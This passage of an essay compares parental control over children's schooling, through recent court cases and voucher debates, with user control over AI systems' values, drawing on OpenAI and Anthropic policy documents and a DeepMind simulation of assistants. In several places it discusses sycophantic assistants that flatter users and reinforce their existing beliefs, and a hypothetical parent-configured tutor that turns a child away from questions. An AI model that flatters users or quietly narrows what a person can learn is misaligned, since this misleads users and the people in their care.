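The legal commentator Ilya Shapiro welcomes *Mirabelli* as restoring something parents had lost. In *The Supreme Court Restores Parental Rights*, he writes that the Court has signalled that parents are "more than just bystanders". Natural-law writers would add that parents always had the right and judges have now recognised it.

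The justices did not put it that way. Barrett defends the right as "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition", a test that judges use for rights the Constitution does not list. Under that test, the right depends on what Americans have long accepted, whereas a natural right would exist even in a country that had always ignored it. Americans have also long accepted compulsory schooling and required subjects. Believers in parental sovereignty can therefore take some comfort from the result, but they can make little use of the reasoning against a civics requirement.

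Kagan also noticed an inconsistency. When Tennessee banned gender-transition medical treatment for minors, several parents who wanted it for their children relied on some of the same precedents, and the Court declined to hear that part of their case. Defenders of the Court can reasonably answer that a parent's right to take part in a child's medical decisions does not include a right to treatment that the law forbids to all minors. But this answer treats a parent's judgment as subject to a general law, and believers in parental sovereignty deny that this is true of schooling.

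Critics worry more about the child. *Supreme Court Holds Schools Likely Required to Inform Parents* (Keaveney, 2026) describes a conflict between parents' right to instil their values and transgender children's right to declare their own identities. No opinion in *Mirabelli* treats the child as having such a right. Her privacy appears only as an interest California claimed on her behalf. Douglas made a similar complaint on behalf of the teenagers in *Yoder*.

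The complaint is strongest for an older pupil with good reason to fear her parents' reaction. The exception for abuse will help her only if somebody can show the danger in advance, and parents who would throw their daughter out may never have hit her. The complaint is weaker for a ten-year-old with kind parents, because her school would be keeping something important about her health from them.

Shelters in Washington State that take in runaway children must normally contact the parents within 72 hours, but the state has widened the exceptions. LGB Courage Coalition's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear Important Parents' Rights Case on Monday* explains that until 2023 only likely abuse or neglect excused a shelter from doing so. Since then, a shelter may also notify a state department instead of the parents if the child is seeking reproductive care or treatment related to gender. The group, which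 filed briefs for parents challenging the law, objects that this treats seeking such treatment as equal to abuse as a reason for not contacting parents.

A law professor replies in Truthout's *This Supreme Court Case Could Open the Floodgates to Anti-Trans Lawsuits* (2026) that none of these parents has a child in a shelter, and that the law does not regulate anything they do or say. The Supreme Court scheduled argument for 7 December 2026, limited to whether the parents may sue. The larger question, which also arose over educational neglect, is whether a legislature may keep adding reasons to leave parents out. If it may, parents' authority lasts only as long as legislators agree with them, but if it may add none, a child whose danger fits no existing category has nobody to turn to.

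Other critics are concerned with equality. Bowman's worry about parents who change public schools for everyone hardly applies to a mother who asks only that her own son sit in the library. Public money raises a different problem, because a $7,000 voucher is most useful to a family that can add the $3,000 needed for a $10,000 school, and a poor family may get nothing from it. A larger payment for poor families would reduce the gap without taking decisions away from parents.

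## User control of AI values as a parallel case

People who build and use AI systems now argue over who should decide the systems' values, much as people argue over who should decide what schools teach. An assistant such as ChatGPT can hardly answer questions about religion, sex and politics without favouring some values over others. Those values could come from the company that builds the assistant, from the public acting through government, or from the user. Under user-controlled values, each user decides which values an AI system expresses and acts on, much as each parent would decide what a child learns under parental sovereignty.

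Gutmann wrote about schools and did not compare them with AI. The arguments for parental control of schooling and user control of AI values are very similar, but an argument that succeeds for one may fail for the other.

### The case for leaving values to users

Developers commonly shape an assistant by asking people to compare pairs of answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. If a company pools everybody's judgments, it gets one standard for all users. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* that such methods "implicitly enforce a consensus that does not exist". Suppose half the users want blunt medical advice and half want gentle advice. Training on the average may give everyone a compromise that few of them wanted.

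Minorities have the most to lose from averaging people's values. Blair, Larson and Law warn in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) that averaging can suppress unusual preferences. They built a system that learns one person's idea of a value through conversation, and asked 21 people to use it to define "respectful" behaviour for a simulated apple-picker with neighbours. One user might think it enough for the apple-picker to stay out of other people's orchards, while another might also expect it to help with the litter. The participants' definitions varied widely, and the system captured them more accurately than the simpler methods they compared it with.

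Some evidence also suggests that pooled judgments favour particular groups. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, which found that this kind of training moved language models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people. The models reflected the views of older and religious adults less well. The hypothetical religious parents would probably have expected this result, though models have changed a great deal since the study.

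Even a perfectly fair average would leave one company making decisions for hundreds of millions of people, and any mistake would reach all of them at once. OpenAI acknowledged in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) that trying to make all of these decisions alone would break its commitment to avoid "undue concentration of power". Handing the decisions to a government would not remove the worry. Mill objected to state schooling because it would mould people to suit whoever held power, and a government that set the values of every AI assistant could do much the same to adults.

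Users may also notice problems that experts miss. *User-Driven Value Alignment* (Fan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines how people tried to correct AI companions, chatbots that users treat as friends or partners, after the companions made discriminatory remarks. The researchers analysed 77 complaints on social media and interviewed 20 experienced users, whose methods ranged from gentle persuasion to anger. Some thought of the companion as a kind of baby, which strengthens the comparison with parents. These users wanted their companions to be less prejudiced, but the same control would let other users ask for more prejudice.

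The case for letting users control an AI's values is stronger than the case for parental sovereignty when an adult is choosing only for herself. A woman setting up her own assistant doesn't have to rely on Fried's doubtful step from control over her own values to control over her child's.

Her claim weakens when the assistant's actions affect other people. Blair and colleagues also asked nine people about ethical decisions by self-driving cars. A passenger can reasonably choose a slow, smooth journey over a fast one. But pedestrians, who never agreed to her settings, have an obvious interest in how the car weighs their safety against hers.

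### Broad bounds and individual choice

The full counterpart of parental sovereignty would be unlimited user control. No company or public body could overrule a user's choice of values for an AI. Taken literally, this would allow an assistant that helps its user build a bomb. A defender of user control could make an exception for serious harm to others, but would then have to define "serious", just as a defender of parental sovereignty has to define "neglect".

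Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defends a more limited view. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he favours giving users "a lot of freedom, within broad bounds society has to decide on". OpenAI had published earlier versions of this view. In 2023 it wanted each user to be able to customise AI "up to limits defined by society", even when other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with the results. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI asks society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" and hopes that the world's institutions will eventually settle them.

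OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* would give the public a larger role by having people around the world decide democratically on the defaults as well as the bounds. A default is what the assistant does unless told otherwise. Many users will probably never change one, so whoever chooses the defaults may influence more conversations than whoever chooses the bounds.

Altman's formula resembles Friedman's 1955 voucher plan much more than parental sovereignty. Both may give the individual a wide choice, but only within limits set by the public, so the individual's freedom depends on how strict those limits are. If society forbids only help with weapons and serious crimes, users can choose nearly everything else, but if it also forbids contempt for any religious group, an assistant could not repeat much of what some families say at home.

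Friedman's standard also differs from Altman's bounds in that it requires approved schools to teach certain things, whereas a rule against bomb-making instructions doesn't require anybody to learn anything. Altman's bounds could therefore be strict and still do nothing to introduce users to other people's beliefs, which was a large part of the reason for requiring a minimum in schools.

The nearest thing to required content is a commitment to accuracy. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that users can ask for more empathy or more directness, but that these controls "don't change the facts". Like Mill's rule that examiners should stick to facts, this safeguard is incomplete, because an assistant can get every fact right and still slant its account by what it leaves out.

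The bounds on users' control may also change. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) promises users "very broad latitude" and says that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. But he can also imagine periods in which OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". He has good reason to allow for this, because a more capable system can do more harm with the same instructions, but it means users' freedom depends on terms the company expects to revise.

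### Who sets the limits now

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains some rules at what it calls the root level and many defaults below them. Users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override many of the defaults but none of the root-level rules. For example, according to OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, ChatGPT does not flirt much by default, but an adult who asks for flirtatious conversation should get it.

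According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. A safety rule therefore outranks a user's request for help making a bomb. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists the order as OpenAI, then the developer, then the user. A parent in the user's position would rank below both the ministry of education and the owner of the school.

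Users customise the model within "platform-level rules" set by OpenAI, although Altman's formula gives society the job of setting the limits. OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* calls these boundaries "common-sense" and places them in the company's usage policies. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the Model Spec kept some rules outside the order of authority. A revision brought all of them inside it, so whoever controls the platform level can change the rest.

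Anthropic, a rival company, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Businesses and users can adjust many of Claude's defaults, but they can't change a short list of absolute prohibitions that Anthropic wrote, such as the one on helping to make biological weapons. Tomašev and colleagues describe the document as distinguishing clear rules, which people can predict but which may fail in unforeseen cases, from judgment, which can adapt to them. Users can look up a rule in advance, but they may discover a limit that depends on judgment only when they run into it. Gutmann's ban on repression was hard to reduce to a list of subjects because such a list could also fail in unforeseen cases.

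Citizens have some influence over these limits because their laws bind companies. In early guidance, OpenAI told the people who rated its models' answers that the models should not complete requests for illegal content. But a law against bomb-making does not settle how an assistant should discuss abortion, and for now companies mostly decide such questions.

Giving the public more say has proved difficult, and OpenAI admitted in 2023 that it didn't yet know how to design a democratic mechanism for doing so. The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* recalls that Altman talked in 2016 about letting "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board for AI. The article questions whether a group of key players could state a broad consensus on behalf of humanity. The doubt is fair, but a public body can adopt rules without a consensus, as school boards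 do.

In an experiment summarised by Tomašev and colleagues, Huang and colleagues took the principles for a model from public deliberation. The resulting model showed less bias on nine social measures and did as well as before on standard tests of ability. The public can evidently supply workable principles, but the developer still decides whether to adopt them.

A defender of the companies might answer that users can switch assistants, just as Friedman's parents could switch schools. Competition gives a company a reason not to set needlessly narrow limits, but it gives much less protection to people affected by somebody else's assistant, because they are not the customer. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, argue that an assistant should respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, and that its principles should come from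 "fair deliberation at the societal level". Of the writers on AI discussed here, they come closest to Gutmann's proposal for sharing authority over schools.

### Whether an assistant can hold its user back

A child can lose options through ignorance, missing skills or the difficulty of leaving a community. An adult whose assistant reflects his present values might lose some more subtly, because the assistant keeps reinforcing what he already thinks. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind explored this possibility with a mathematical model rather than a study of people.

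They simulated 1,000 users, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers represents each user's values, of which 40 concern the whole society and 20 concern only the user's own group. A second list represents the values that best fit present circumstances, and it changes over time, either slowly or in sudden jumps. At each step four things alter a user's values:

1. They change slightly at random.
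2. They move towards the average of the user's acquaintances.
3. They move towards the values that fit his circumstances, as he learns from experience.
4. They move towards the assistant's record of what he has valued in the past.

The assistant also updates its record as the user changes, but with a delay. The researchers varied how much influence the assistant and acquaintances had, how quickly the assistant updated its record, and how fast and how suddenly circumstances changed.

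For one user in steadily changing circumstances, they worked out how far his values end up behind. Measured in steps of the simulation, their result amounts to

lag = (1/w) × (1 + α/λ)

where w is how fast the user learns from his circumstances, α is the strength of the assistant's influence, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its record. The paper's default value for w is 0.05. Putting that into the equation, together with an extension for assistants that also filter what the user learns about the world, gives these figures:

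| Assistant's influence (α) | Speed of updates (λ) | Share of the user's learning that the assistant filters | Steps behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | None | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | None | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | None | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Half | 90 |

A user without an assistant lags by 20 steps because learning takes time. An assistant with the default settings doubles that lag, and one with five times the influence multiplies it by six. Faster updates remove most of the extra lag. Filtering adds a lot of lag because it weakens the user's own learning and strengthens the assistant's influence.

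The user may not notice any of this. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record no longer matches their values. But that mismatch depends only on how fast circumstances change and how fast the assistant updates, not on how much influence it has. A user could therefore be 120 steps behind and still find that the assistant understands him as well as ever. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap worse by hiding the mismatch that might have warned him.

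The researchers also simulated a sudden, very large change in users' circumstances. Weakly influenced users soon recovered, while strongly influenced ones stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants. "Trapped" is probably too strong a word, because the researchers also prove that in their basic model the effect of a single shock always fades, though it fades slowly for strongly influenced users. They stopped the simulation 120 steps after the shock. By then, under their equations and default settings, a strongly influenced user would have a little over a third of the distance left to cover, and a weakly influenced one about a sixteenth.

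A more basic limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the model treats whatever fits present circumstances as the right thing to value. An Amish farmer who deliberately keeps his way of life would score as badly adapted, as would someone who kept believing in human rights while his society abandoned them. On Koganzon's reading, Locke wanted parents to teach children this kind of resistance to fashion. The simulation can show how an assistant might slow a change of mind, but not whether the change would have been an improvement. It also assumes that assistants draw people back towards their past values, so it can't be evidence that they do.

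The simulated users also don't choose any values for their assistants, which infer them from past behaviour. If a man wrote down his values at twenty and never changed the settings again, his assistant would work from a record that never updates, which is the worst case in the equation. But he could also use the settings to keep his options open, for example by telling the assistant to argue against him every week.

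As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence, and update faster, when its user's values have fallen behind his circumstances. Somebody would have to judge when this had happened, and the researchers concede that a real system would need indirect signals to do so. Believers in parental sovereignty will recognise the difficulty, because they have heard officials describe a family's beliefs as behind the times.

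Values set by a company raise a different problem, because they draw every user towards the same point. An appendix to the paper models this by adding a fixed set of developer's values. Suppose two groups start at +1 and −1 on some question and have no contact with each other, and that an assistant with the default influence gives a neutral constitution the same weight as the user's own values. The groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them. Pluralists fear this kind of uniform error from governments, and it is a reason to prefer user control to a single company standard.

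But user control may produce less variety than it seems to offer. The same appendix describes assistants that learn from each other's output, so that their models of their users become more alike even if the users never meet. A country might have a million differently configured assistants and still have few independent sources of opinion, just as a million families may all buy the same textbooks.

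### Whether citizens stop listening to each other

OpenAI warned in 2023 that extreme customisation could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". If a socialist and a conservative each have an assistant that agrees with them, each may come to find the other's views incomprehensible as well as wrong. They will still have to live under laws they make together, which is why Gutmann argued that citizens should have a say in how other people's children learn.

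Tomašev and colleagues describe another way one person's assistant could affect everyone else. They assume that institutions gradually follow the population's average values. If institutions adjust at the same rate as people learn, the equations imply that society changes at half the speed its circumstances would otherwise produce, or a third with default assistants. People who never use an assistant would also live with this slower change. Whether they have reason to complain depends, again, on the direction in which society was changing.

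Experiments on real people have mostly tested persuasion, and Tomašev and colleagues summarise three of them. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was arguing with, was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4 per cent of the time. Costello and colleagues (2024) found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months.

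These experiments show that AI systems can change what people believe, for better as well as worse. They are weaker evidence about user-controlled values, because in each the AI argued for or leaned towards a position the user had not chosen. An assistant that reflects a woman's own politics may make her more certain of them, or less able to explain why anybody disagrees, without persuading her of anything new. Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) reports that accidental persuasion by AI worries Altman more than a deliberate takeover. Such an effect would be hard to spot, since no one would have intended it.

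An experiment could randomly assign each participant an assistant set to their own political values, one with the company's defaults, or one that regularly presents the opposing case. After six months, researchers could ask participants to state their opponents' best argument, and ask some of those opponents whether the statement was fair. Participants could also answer the tolerance questions used in the studies of private schools. The results of those studies are a reason not to assume that the critics are right.

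Even a bad result would not settle what a government may do. Requiring a school to describe other religions to a ten-year-old is a fairly mild use of public power, but requiring every adult's AI assistant to add the opposing view to each political answer would treat voters as pupils. Brighouse's objection about manufactured consent would also apply, because the government would be shaping the opinions by which citizens judge it. A democracy has a much stronger case for requiring that assistants with a setting for adding opposing views make it easy to find.

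### Where the comparison breaks down

A parent choosing a school exercises authority over a child, who can neither refuse nor leave, whereas an adult choosing an AI assistant's values controls a tool for his own use. The strongest objections to parental sovereignty were made on the child's behalf, but an adult user who objects to the values he chose can change them himself.

Settings are also easier to undo than schooling. A user who regrets making his assistant devout can make it secular in a minute, while a woman who regrets her schooling may need years of evening classes. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the assistant has been influencing the person who would have to change the setting, and in a trust trap he sees no reason to change it. Similarly, people can spend a whole evening on an app they are free to close. Altman thinks social media feeds serve people's short-term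 preferences by overriding their long-term ones.

Users have no vote on a company's decisions, and in this respect they are worse off than parents. Parents who dislike a curriculum can vote against the school board, and even a parent who always loses has the same vote as everyone else. Users who dislike a company's limits can only complain or leave. The company can also, without asking them, change a model they have relied on for years.

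Under Altman's formula, adults choose values for themselves, and they have a better claim to do so than parents have to choose values for a child. But companies now set the outer limits, and they have a weaker claim to do so than the public bodies that set standards for schools.

### When the user is a parent

The two cases are nearly the same when parents choose the values of an AI that teaches their child. The child, not the parents, then has to live with the results.

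The parental controls that OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT in September 2025 stop well short of this. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off features such as voice conversations and the memory of earlier chats. They may also receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. Parents can't ordinarily read the conversations, and the teenager can unlink the accounts, though the parents are notified. These powers resemble being informed and opting out. They don't let parents choose which religious or moral views the assistant presents as true, which the company still decides.

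AI tutors configured by parents could make the private tuition that Locke and Rothbard preferred cheap enough for most families. Education savings accounts already use public money to pay for tutoring, so they might cover AI tutors too.

Suppose the hypothetical parents tell such a tutor to teach their daughter reading and arithmetic, to present their faith as true, and to change the subject if she asks what the neighbours believe or how laws are made. Ebels-Duggan's argument against neutral teaching supports presenting the faith as true, but a tutor could satisfy that argument and still describe other faiths accurately.

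The last instruction is harder to defend. If a textbook omitted other religions, the girl might still ask a teacher about them, but this tutor would be the teacher, and it would turn her away each time she asked. If it also supplied most of what she read, her situation would be close to the model's case of an assistant that filters nearly everything its user learns, where the lag grows without limit. She couldn't change the settings, and she might not know there were any. Gutmann wrote her ban on repression for schools, but it forbids this kind of restriction.

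A configurable tutor would, however, be unusually easy to inspect. Mill's proposal required examining the child, and Friedman's required inspecting the school. An official could instead question a copy of the tutor under the parents' settings, without entering the home or testing the child. If the tutor gave a fair account of other religions and of how laws are made, the parents could keep all their other settings private. Believers in parental sovereignty would be right to object that the public was still setting a minimum, but it is hard to think of one that intrudes less on a family.

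The company that built the tutor might set its own limits before any official intervened. A rule that users may not change the facts would stop the parents from having their daughter falsely taught that the neighbours worship idols. Under the same rule, a private company would overrule parents who reject the scientific account of evolution, though their state lets them teach what they like about it at home. Parents could look for a company with looser rules, but if they found one, their child's education would depend on what that company was willing to sell.
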